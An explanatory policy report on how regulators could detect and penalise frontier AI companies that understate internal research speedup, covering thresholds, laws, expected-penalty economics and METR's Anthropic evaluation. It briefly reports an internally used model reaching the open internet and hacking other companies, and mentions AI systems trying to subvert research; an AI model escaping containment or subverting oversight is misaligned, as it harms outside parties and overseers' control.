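# Deterring False Reports of Internal AI Research Speedup: Detection, Penalties and Stakes

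## What is internal AI research speedup, and who has to report it?

Internal AI research speedup is how many times faster a company makes AI progress with its own AI systems than it would without them. At a speedup of 2, the company makes in one year the progress that would otherwise take two, while a speedup of 1 means the systems make no difference. The figure matters mainly for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, because they now use those models for much of their own research.

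AI researchers think up ideas, decide which to test, design experiments, write the code, run it on large numbers of specialised chips and interpret the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) review each of these stages in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They find that AI is well established in coding, but its use in choosing between ideas was still in early experiments when they wrote.

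Outsiders want to know the speedup because it affects how much time they have to prepare. If AI progress doubles its pace, the benefits arrive sooner, but so do abilities that help people build weapons or break into computer systems, and legislatures and safety researchers may keep working at their old speed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to an August report on the letter's argument by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

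### Three quantities with one name

Internal AI research speedup, written *s*, refers to capability growth, which is how much faster the overall ability of a company's models rises. Better methods for building AI are only one source of that growth, since companies also buy more chips. People also use "speedup" for at least two other things. Staff speedup is how much faster researchers and engineers get through their tasks, and research pace is how much faster the company finds better methods.

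Measures of speedup can differ widely within one company, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a team needs 20 days to find one improvement, with 10 days spent on its own work and 10 waiting for experiments to finish on the chips. AI tools then make the team ten times faster at its own work. That work shrinks from 10 days to 1, the waiting stays at 10, and the team finds an improvement every 11 days. Staff speedup is 10, but research runs only 1.8 times as fast (20 divided by 11). Suppose also that better methods and additional chips each normally contribute half of the growth in capability, and that the company adds chips no faster than before. Half of the growth now runs at 1.8 times the old pace and half at the old pace, so capability grows about 1.4 times as fast. The company's *s* is therefore about 1.4, even though every employee could truthfully report a tenfold gain.

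Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the same chain in the opposite direction, starting from a company whose capability growth has doubled and estimating the staff speedup behind it. Methods supply only part of the growth, so they would have to improve at perhaps 2 to 3 times the old rate. For the next step Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on two inputs, and gives staff labour and experiments equal weight:

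research pace = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power keeps to its past trend, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speedup, so making methods improve 2 to 3 times faster takes about 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra calls the result very uncertain, though it is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

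For the invented company, Cotra's formula converts a tenfold staff speedup into a research pace of 3.2 (the square root of 10) and capability growth of about 2.1, compared with 1.4 in the first calculation. The results differ only because the first calculation assumes that fast staff still have to wait for every experiment, while Cotra's formula assumes they can partly make up for scarce chips, say by running fewer and better experiments. Two honest analysts who agree on the staff speedup could therefore disagree about whether the company's capability growth is above 2.

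### A threshold at 2

A doubling of the rate of AI progress already has consequences at one company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the version in effect since 8 July 2026 includes a threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which means that Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in the aggregate capabilities of AI.

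The doubling has to hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than from extra staff, extra chips or general productivity gains, and that the trend points to still greater acceleration.

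A footnote in the policy gives the arithmetic. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, the combined advance is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold advance (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one year.

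Anthropic states in the same footnote that doubling researchers' productivity is a different matter. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean either capabilities or productivity. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this ambiguity in its log of changes when it settled the wording in April, and described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. The choice still matters a great deal when comparing reported figures, because the invented company with an *s* of 1.4 would be far past a threshold of 2 for productivity but well short of a threshold of 2 for capability.

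Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic classes it as "highly capable". The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers such a model but omits information that an outside safety researcher would need, at least one external reviewer must examine the full version and comment publicly. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it also commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic itself determines whether it has reached the threshold.

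That decision may be close. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the company's "early warning threshold". Readers cannot fully check the underlying measurements, because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

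### What the law requires now

No US federal, California, New York or European Union law requires a company to report a speedup number, but several laws do require reports on related subjects.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

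A company can assess catastrophic risk without estimating *s*, so that summary might not include a speedup figure, even though it would be the natural place for one. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that volunteers a figure may take on legal risk it could avoid by leaving the figure out.

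New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties to publish a framework and report incidents from 1 January 2027. IFP found that neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 requires disclosure specific to automated R&D. It cites, as an example, a recent incident in which a model that OpenAI was using internally reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, and IFP thinks this protection could extend to an employee who reasonably believes that automated R&D is creating a catastrophic danger.

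The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider. But testing whether a model could automate research does not show how much faster the company's research now moves. The Act's preamble also excludes, under certain conditions, models that a provider uses purely for internal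 processes, and these may include a company's strongest research model.

### Two bills in Congress

Two federal bills would bring governments closer to learning the speedup figure. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's requirements increase with the size of the developer, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of those cosponsors. Companies with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to publish a framework that covers decisions about internal use, undergo a yearly independent compliance audit, and report catastrophic risk from their models,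 including from internal use. IFP notes that the reports on internal use would go confidentially to the Department of Commerce.

Companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain a licensed independent verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. This may be the bill's most important provision for speedup, since it would let an outsider see the evidence. The reports would still be about catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as SB 53 does, and no company would have to state *s*. The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on these subjects, a clause aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315.

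The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, comes closest to requiring developers to report speedup. The Secretary of Commerce would designate the models and developers it covers. Those developers would have seven days to report certain events, including evidence that a model has shown the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" the research, development or improvement of advanced AI. The bill sets no numerical threshold, and a company that didn't want to report could argue that either of two conditions was unmet. The model must have shown the ability "when unprompted", which might exclude the ordinary case of a model that speeds up research because staff told it to. The developer must also know or reasonably believe that the development could have serious implications for national security or public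 safety.

Moran's bill would make candour less risky for companies in return for their reports. It would exempt the reports from public disclosure and generally bar governments from using the information in them to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself.

Neither bill is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to meet transparency requirements, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

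### Proposals to measure and share more

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of automated AI research that companies could report, either voluntarily or because they were required to. Two bear most directly on speedup. The first, compute efficiency, is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. It tracks progress itself, but a rise in efficiency may come from better data or larger training runs as well as from AI assistance. The second is staff surveys, which would ask researchers how much faster they work on particular tasks with AI tools, and how much they expect the tools to speed up AI progress over the next six months. Surveys are cheap, but the answers are subjective, and most of the questions concern staff speedup.

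Neither of these is among the metrics that Chan and colleagues put forward for confidential reporting to governments. For that purpose they choose four others:

- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run;
- incidents in which AI systems try to subvert the research process;
- how the company divides its computing power among activities;
- computing power's share of total spending on AI research.

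A government could watch these for signs of automation, but it could not calculate *s* from them. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments might collect the data as industry-wide aggregates, which would protect commercial secrets but hide which company had passed a threshold. They warn that even these indirect measures could be misreported, since researchers may have reputational reasons to understate how much AI contributed to a decision.

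IFP wants companies to report more detail than this, most of it publicly. Its list includes how quickly each company's models are improving, broken down by cause, changes in research staffing, and the ratio of computing power used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones. With all of that, outsiders could make a fair attempt at estimating *s* themselves. IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical objections manageable, but it opposes a legal mandate for these metrics. It wants Congress to limit compulsory disclosure to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents in which companies specify how their models should behave. Under a voluntary system, a company can publish only the measures that suit it, which would be those showing a low speedup if a high one would bring restrictions.

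The federal arrangement is also voluntary. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines concern people and procedures, so auditors will have a speedup figure to examine only if the standards require one or the company chooses to produce one.

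Under any of these schemes, the figure would have to come from the company. Its staff have the usage logs, the unreleased models and the record of how fast earlier models improved, so they can estimate *s* better than outsiders can. Its managers may also prefer to report a lower number, since a high one could bring external review, delay or new legal duties. The company understates the speedup if the figure it reports, *r*, is lower than the *s* it believes to be true. An honest estimate that later proves too low does not count as understatement. A government that made reporting compulsory would need some reason to think that *r* equals *s*.

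## How does the expected-penalty calculation apply to a reported number?

A government can make honest reporting worthwhile by ensuring that a company loses more from a false report, on average, than it gains. The standard model comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974) assumed in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. In this model, offenders may have the same motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as burglary and murder, so it applies easily to a false report.

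The calculation needs three quantities. The gain, *G*, is what the company expects to win by understating its speedup. The sanction, *F*, is what it loses if the government punishes it, usually a fine. The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that a false report ends in that sanction. A risk-neutral company cares only about averages, so it treats a 10% chance of losing $1 billion like a certain loss of $100 million. The threat of a fine deters such a company when

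p × F ≥ G

The smallest fine that satisfies this condition, the break-even fine, is *G* divided by *p*. For a hypothetical gain of $100 million, the break-even fine is $100 million if the government punishes every false report, $1 billion if it punishes one in ten, and $10 billion if it punishes one in a hundred.

The value of *p* can be much lower than the chance of an inspection. Somebody has to check the report, the check has to contradict it, the regulator has to prove it false, and officials have to impose the penalty. If each step succeeds half the time, *p* is 1 in 16 and the fine has to be 16 times the gain. Polinsky and Shavell's survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) likewise multiplies the chance of detecting an offender by the chance that the investigation then ends in a fine.

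Polinsky and Shavell's standard formula instead sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm. A factory owner then pollutes only if avoiding the pollution would cost more than the damage, which they regard as the right outcome. A government that requires honest reports presumably doesn't want companies to lie whenever lying is valuable enough, and it would struggle to put a price on the harm from one hidden speedup figure. If the aim is to stop false reports altogether, the fine has to be based on what the company gains from them.

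Dividing *G* by *p* also assumes that a company keeps its gain after regulators catch it. If it had to hand the gain back as well as pay the fine, the break-even fine would fall by *G*. With a gain of $100 million and a *p* of 10%, the fine would be $900 million instead of $1 billion, so the correction matters little when detection is unlikely.

### High fines and rare checks

Since a risk-neutral company responds only to the product of *p* and *F*, a government could cut *p* by 90%, multiply the fine by ten and deter the company just as well. Becker pointed out that this saves money, because inspectors and courts are expensive while a fine only transfers money from the offender to the public. If offenders are risk neutral, society does best by pushing the probability "arbitrarily close to zero" and raising the punishment to match. Polinsky and Shavell add that nobody can pay more than they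 own, so in the simplest version of the theory the cheapest policy is to set the fine at the offender's entire wealth and then choose how often to check. They think governments could move some way in this direction, because fines for offences such as workplace safety breaches are often tiny compared with a company's assets.

The argument is appealing for speedup reports because a proper check would take skilled evaluators with access to unreleased models and internal logs. A government might audit one company in twenty and multiply the fine to compensate. But raising *F* may lower *p*. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 10% when the fine is $1 billion, and that officials pursue only a fifth as many cases when the fine is $5 billion. *p* then falls to 2%, and the expected penalty stays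 at $100 million.

Rare checks can also weaken the enforcement of other rules. Polinsky and Shavell describe "general enforcement", in which one inspection can reveal several kinds of offence, as when a tax auditor finds different errors in the same return. Auditors who visit an AI company to check its speedup figure might also look at its incident reports and security. If a government raises the fine for a false speedup figure so that it can make fewer visits, it is also less likely to find more dangerous violations, for which the fine may already be at its maximum.

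Attitudes to risk also change the calculation. A risk-averse company dislikes a 1% chance of losing $10 billion more than a certain loss of $100 million, though the two are equal on average. A rare, enormous fine therefore deters it more than *p* × *F* implies, and Becker concluded that risk aversion strengthens the case for checking rarely. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that fines should generally stay below the maximum when people are risk averse, because they count the burden of bearing a large risk as a loss to society even when an offender bears it, which Becker's measure of social loss does not.

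Some offenders may prefer risk. Judges had long believed that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a proportionally harsher sentence, and Becker showed that, in his model, this can be true only if offenders prefer risk. Early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States fitted that pattern, but they covered individuals, so they are weak evidence about companies. Shareholders with many other investments may be close to risk-neutral about one company's fine, while an executive who would lose their career over it may be much more cautious. The calculations below assume a risk-neutral company, which keeps the arithmetic simple but could make a fine look like a weaker or stronger deterrent than it is.

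### Choosing how far to understate

A company that reports its speedup can choose any figure, whereas a burglar only chooses whether to break into a house. Taxpayers face the same kind of choice as the company when they declare their income, and Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard model of it in 1972. Sandmo's later survey, *An Evasive Topic*, compares the taxpayer to an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. Declared income is the safe asset because the taxpayer knows how much tax they will pay on it. Undeclared income is the risky one because it escapes tax if nobody discovers it but is charged at a higher penalty rate if somebody does.

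Write *t* for the ordinary tax rate and θ for the penalty rate, which includes the tax itself. The taxpayer will hide at least some income if

t > p × θ

If the penalty rate is twice the ordinary tax rate, the model predicts that a taxpayer will hide income whenever the chance of discovery, *p*, is below one half. Sandmo notes that realistic audit rates are well below 10%, so the model seems to imply that almost everyone cheats. Fewer people cheat than that, partly because taxpayers often overestimate the chance of discovery, and partly because employers in most Western countries report wages directly to the tax authority, which makes *p* practically 1 for that income. No comparable third party reports an AI company's speedup to a regulator.

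The condition does not depend on risk aversion. Cautious taxpayers hide less than bold ones, but they still hide something if the odds are favourable, because a very small gamble carries almost no risk. The same would hold for a cautious company deciding whether to understate its figure slightly. The model also assumes that discovery always leads to conviction. Sandmo acknowledges that this is a simplification, since a court may reject the tax authority's assessment.

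To adapt the model, replace hidden income with the gap between the true speedup and the reported one, *s* − *r*. Suppose that a company's duties grow gradually with the figure it reports, so that each tenth it leaves out saves it some money. A risk-neutral company will widen the gap as long as the next step adds more to its gain than to its expected penalty. It stops where

extra gain from a slightly larger gap = extra expected penalty from a slightly larger gap

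In an invented case, every tenth of difference between the reported and true numbers saves the company $80 million, and the chance of punishment is 10%. The fine rises with the square of the gap, from $200 million for one tenth to $800 million for two tenths and $1.8 billion for three.

| Gap (s − r) | Gain | Expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $80 million | $20 million | $60 million |
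| 0.2 | $160 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| 0.3 | $240 million | $180 million | $60 million |
| 0.4 | $320 million | $320 million | $0 |

The company does best by understating its speedup by 0.2. If the regulator doubles the chance of punishment to 20%, the best understatement shrinks to 0.1. The chance must reach 40% before the company does as well by reporting honestly as by telling the smallest lie.

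In this example, the company keeps its lie moderate only because the fine rises faster than the gap. If the fine were proportional to the gap and the chance of punishment were the same for every gap, a risk-neutral company would either report honestly or understate by as much as it could. A flat fine for any false report would give a company that had already decided to lie no reason to keep the lie small. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this problem as marginal deterrence, which means giving people who break the law anyway a reason to do less harm. They also warn that a schedule that starts low enough to rise steeply may punish minor offences too lightly to deter them.

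Allingham and Sandmo based the penalty on the income that the taxpayer hid. In 1974 Shlomo Yitzhaki considered a penalty based on the tax evaded, and this apparently small correction changed what the model implies about tax rates. In the original version, a higher tax rate has two opposing effects. It makes each hidden dollar more valuable, but it also leaves the taxpayer poorer and so, on the usual assumption about risk, more cautious. Now suppose that a taxpayer who is caught pays a multiple *m* of the tax evaded. A higher tax rate raises the gain and the penalty in the same proportion, and the condition for cheating becomes

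p × m < 1

The tax rate is no longer in the calculation, so it affects evasion only through taxpayers' caution. The model therefore predicts that higher taxes lead to less evasion. Much of the evidence from surveys and experiments suggests the opposite, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the model as a description of taxpayers.

Yitzhaki's correction is still useful for designing a penalty. If the fine for a false speedup report is a fixed sum, every new duty that a government attaches to a high speedup increases the incentive to lie. If the fine is a multiple of the company's gain, a new duty raises the expected fine along with the gain. With a *p* of 5%, a fine of 20 times the gain deters a risk-neutral company whether the gain is $50 million or $5 billion. But the gain is harder to establish here than in a tax case. A tax authority can calculate the unpaid tax from the hidden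 income, while a regulator would have to prove in court how much a company had gained from a few more months without restrictions.

### Reports just below a threshold

No one has yet proposed duties that grow gradually with the reported figure. Anthropic's voluntary policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress, and a law might well have a threshold too. With a threshold at 2, a company gets the whole gain from underreporting as soon as its reported figure drops below 2, so reporting 1.9 escapes the same duties as reporting 1.2.

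A company with a true speedup of 2.1 gains nothing by reporting a number further below the threshold of 2 than it has to, and a larger gap between the true and reported figures makes it more likely that an outside estimate will contradict the report. If companies report to one decimal place, its best false report is therefore 1.9. The same is true of a company at 2.4 or 2.8, so dishonest reports would cluster at 1.9 whatever the true figures were. A company at 1.7 is already below the threshold and has no reason to understate its speedup.

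A regulator with hundreds of reports might notice too many at 1.9 and too few between 2.0 and 2.3. That pattern would suggest that some companies were lying, but not which ones. With only a few frontier developers, the regulator wouldn't see this pattern, because two companies reporting 1.9 in the same quarter could easily be a coincidence. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because if duties began at 1.5, the suspicious figure would be 1.4.

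Companies just past the threshold need only small lies, and small lies are the hardest to detect. These companies may not need to lie at all, because reasonable methods can disagree as widely as the 1.4 and 2.1 calculated earlier, and a company near the threshold can look for a defensible method that gives 1.9. If its managers come to believe that result, the report is not an understatement.

Lying becomes riskier for a company over time if its true speedup keeps rising. If the true speedup rises from 2.1 to 2.4 over the following months and the company keeps reporting 1.9, the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5. Understating may therefore be most attractive as a way to delay the duties for a short period.

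### Detection with an imperfect estimate

Whether a regulator can catch a lie of 0.2 depends on how accurately outsiders can measure the speedup. Suppose a competent assessor's estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. About two thirds of estimates fall within σ of the truth.

The regulator can't accuse every company whose estimated speedup is higher than its reported one. Half of all estimates are too high, so half of the honest companies it checked would be accused. Suppose instead that it accuses a company only if the estimate exceeds the report by a margin wide enough to spare 95% of honest companies. If the estimation errors follow a bell curve, that margin is 1.645 × σ.

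In an example with invented numbers, a company with a true speedup of 2.1 reports 1.9 to stay below a threshold of 2. The lie is worth $500 million to the company, σ is 0.4, and the regulator checks half of all reports. We assume for now that every accusation leads to the fine.

The margin is 1.645 × 0.4, or about 0.66, so the regulator accuses the company only if the estimate is above 2.56. The true figure is 2.1, so the assessor would have to overestimate it by at least 0.46, which happens 12.6% of the time. If the assessor's estimate were exactly right, it would be only 0.2 above the report, and the regulator would clear the company.

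If the company had honestly reported 2.1, the regulator would have accused it only after an estimate above 2.76, which happens 5% of the time. Since the regulator checks half of all reports, the overall chance of a fine is 6.3% for the false report and 2.5% for the honest one. Lying raises the chance by about 3.8 percentage points, and this is the net *p* that belongs in the formula:

break-even fine = $500 million ÷ 0.038 ≈ $13 billion

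The fine has to be about 26 times the gain, even though the regulator checks every second report.

### The effect of wrongful accusations

The honest company's risk matters because the company is comparing two options. If it would face some chance of a fine whatever it reported, only the additional chance from lying can deter it. The economist Ivan Png emphasised this point in 1986, and Polinsky and Shavell put it into a formula. Write ε_A for the probability that the authorities let a guilty party go after checking, ε_C for the probability that they punish an innocent one, and *c* for the chance of a check. A risk-neutral company then lies if

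G > (1 − ε_A − ε_C) × c × F

In the running example, the regulator misses 87.4% of the lies it checks and wrongly accuses 5% of honest companies. The bracket is therefore 1 − 0.874 − 0.05, or 0.076, and multiplying it by *c*, which is one half, again gives 3.8%. An extra percentage point of wrongful punishment weakens deterrence as much as an extra point of wrongful acquittal.

A regulator that didn't account for wrongful accusations would divide $500 million by 6.3% and set the fine at about $7.9 billion. The company would still come out about $200 million ahead by lying. At the correct fine of about $13 billion, a lying company expects to lose roughly $830 million and an honest one roughly $330 million. The difference is the required $500 million, but the honest company's expected loss is very large. If the regulator never accused companies reporting 2 or more, the honest company would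 avoid that loss, and the break-even fine would be about $7.9 billion.

Where honest companies do bear such a risk, some may try to leave the regulated activity, for instance by training models just small enough to fall outside the law. Polinsky and Shavell note that raising fines to make up for errors can discourage participation too much, and that a subsidy could in principle correct this. But a legislature seems very unlikely to compensate frontier AI developers for the risk of mistaken fines.

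The regulator could also choose a different margin. Sparing 99% of honest reporters would raise the break-even fine in the example to about $42 billion, because the regulator would catch very few liars. Sparing only 80% would lower the fine to about $6 billion. At the margin that deters best, the regulator would accuse about 60% of the liars it checked and 40% of the honest companies, and the break-even fine would still be about $5 billion. Few courts would tolerate that many false accusations, and accusing an even larger share of companies would weaken deterrence.

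The two errors weaken deterrence equally only if people are risk neutral. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show that if people are risk averse, wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more than wrongful acquittal does. The same fine hurts an honest company more than a dishonest one because the honest company has no gain from lying to offset it. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain, strengthens the effect. Rizzolli and Stanca also suggest that wrongful punishments can leave people without guidance on how to behave. Managers who see regulators fine honest and dishonest companies alike may reasonably conclude that honesty offers little protection.

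The risk of a wrongful accusation can also distort honest reports. According to Polinsky and Shavell, when authorities make errors in judging people's precautions, people often take more care than the law requires to lower their risk of a mistaken penalty. The equivalent here is exaggerating the speedup. A company with a true speedup of 1.8 could report 1.9, remain below the threshold and reduce its chance of a false accusation from 5% to 2.9% if the regulator checks the report. With a fine of $13 billion, that exaggeration lowers the expected penalty by about $140 million. Reports of 1.9 could then come from companies on both sides of the threshold, and the regulator would learn less from them.

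An investigation after the accusation could separate honest companies from liars. The rule in the example is close to strict liability, since the regulator punishes the discrepancy without asking why it arose. Under a fault-based rule, the regulator would have to show that the company had failed to meet some standard of behaviour, such as reporting the figure it believed. Polinsky and Shavell point out that authorities need more information to apply fault-based rules. For a speedup report, investigators would need internal estimates, emails or witnesses.

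Suppose such an investigation always cleared honest companies but proved only half of the real cases. The net *p* in the running example would be 3.2%, and the break-even fine would rise to about $16 billion, because losing half of the convictions would lower *p* more than clearing every honest company would raise it.

### Changing the accuracy and the size of the lie

The break-even fine in the example is very sensitive to σ and to the size of the gap. In each row of the next table, the company reports 1.9, gains $500 million (an invented figure) and has a 50% chance of being checked, and the regulator spares 95% of honest reporters.

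| True speedup | Measurement error (σ) | Chance that a check flags the false report | Net p | Break-even fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.1 | 63.9% | 29.4% | $1.7 billion |
| 2.1 | 0.2 | 26.0% | 10.5% | $4.8 billion |
| 2.1 | 0.4 | 12.6% | 3.8% | $13.1 billion |
| 2.1 | 0.8 | 8.2% | 1.6% | $31.7 billion |
| 2.3 | 0.4 | 26.0% | 10.5% | $4.8 billion |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 44.2% | 19.6% | $2.5 billion |
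| 3.0 | 0.4 | 86.5% | 40.8% | $1.2 billion |

For a given gain, the fine depends on the gap divided by σ. A lie of 0.4 with an error of 0.4 is as easy to detect as a lie of 0.2 with an error of 0.2, so those two rows have the same fine. A company at 3.0 would probably fail a check if it reported 1.9, and a fine of little more than twice its gain would deter it. That may be too optimistic, because a company with a higher speedup could also have more to gain from hiding it. Doubling the gain doubles the fine in every row.

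In the running example, more accurate checks would lower the break-even fine more than more frequent ones. If the regulator checked every report instead of half, the fine would fall by half, to about $6.6 billion. If it halved the measurement error and kept checking half of the reports, the fine would fall by almost two thirds, to $4.8 billion. Even with perfect measurement, the fine would still be $1 billion if the regulator checked only half of the reports. Becker suggested that better police technology might help explain why punishments had become milder over time, and the same logic would apply to better measurement of speedup.

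Averaging several estimates can reduce the error. If four assessors each had an independent error of 0.4, the average of their estimates would have an error of 0.2. But if all four relied on the same company logs and staff surveys, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging would remove much less of the error.

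## Why is research speedup so hard to check from outside?

The break-even fine depends heavily on measurement error, and the examples so far used invented numbers for that error. The best real evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR saw far more internal data than outsiders normally do, but its benchmark results still ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, depending on how it analysed the scores.

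### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's summary, reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The evaluators interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling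 the access "unprecedented". The access included Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup and forecasts for a future model.

METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

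This kind of work can test whether a company's records support its conclusions, but it is less able to test whether the records are complete. A company that wanted to hide its speedup could withhold a strong unreleased model or an inconvenient forecast, and evaluators who depend on the company for their data might never notice. Nothing METR has published suggests that Anthropic did this.

METR also disclosed two possible pressures on its judgment. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. And METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

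### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

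The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of test question difficulty. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most fitted the data about equally well.

Adding models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

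The estimate is a ratio, so the earlier period matters as much as the recent one. If Anthropic had an unusually slow stretch before October 2025 and its normal pace was 12 points a year rather than 10, the same 19 points would be an acceleration of 1.6 instead of 1.9. METR listed a slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high. Models also increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further improvement hard to see.

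### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change at Anthropic, but it thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, whereas AI now let them try many more. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

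METR compared Anthropic's pace with its past, whereas *s* compares the pace with what it would be without AI. To convert one into the other, write *a* for the new pace as a multiple of the old one and *k* for the share of the increase that comes from AI. Without AI, the company would still have the old pace plus the rest of the increase, so

s = a ÷ [1 + (1 − k) × (a − 1)]

If the pace doubles and the share is 80%, the pace without AI would be 1.2 and *s* would be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. The next table applies the formula to METR's benchmark estimate and the two ends of its confidence interval. The shares of 60% and 100% are invented alternatives to METR's guess.

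| Pace compared with the past | s if AI's share is 60% | s if AI's share is 80% | s if AI's share is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

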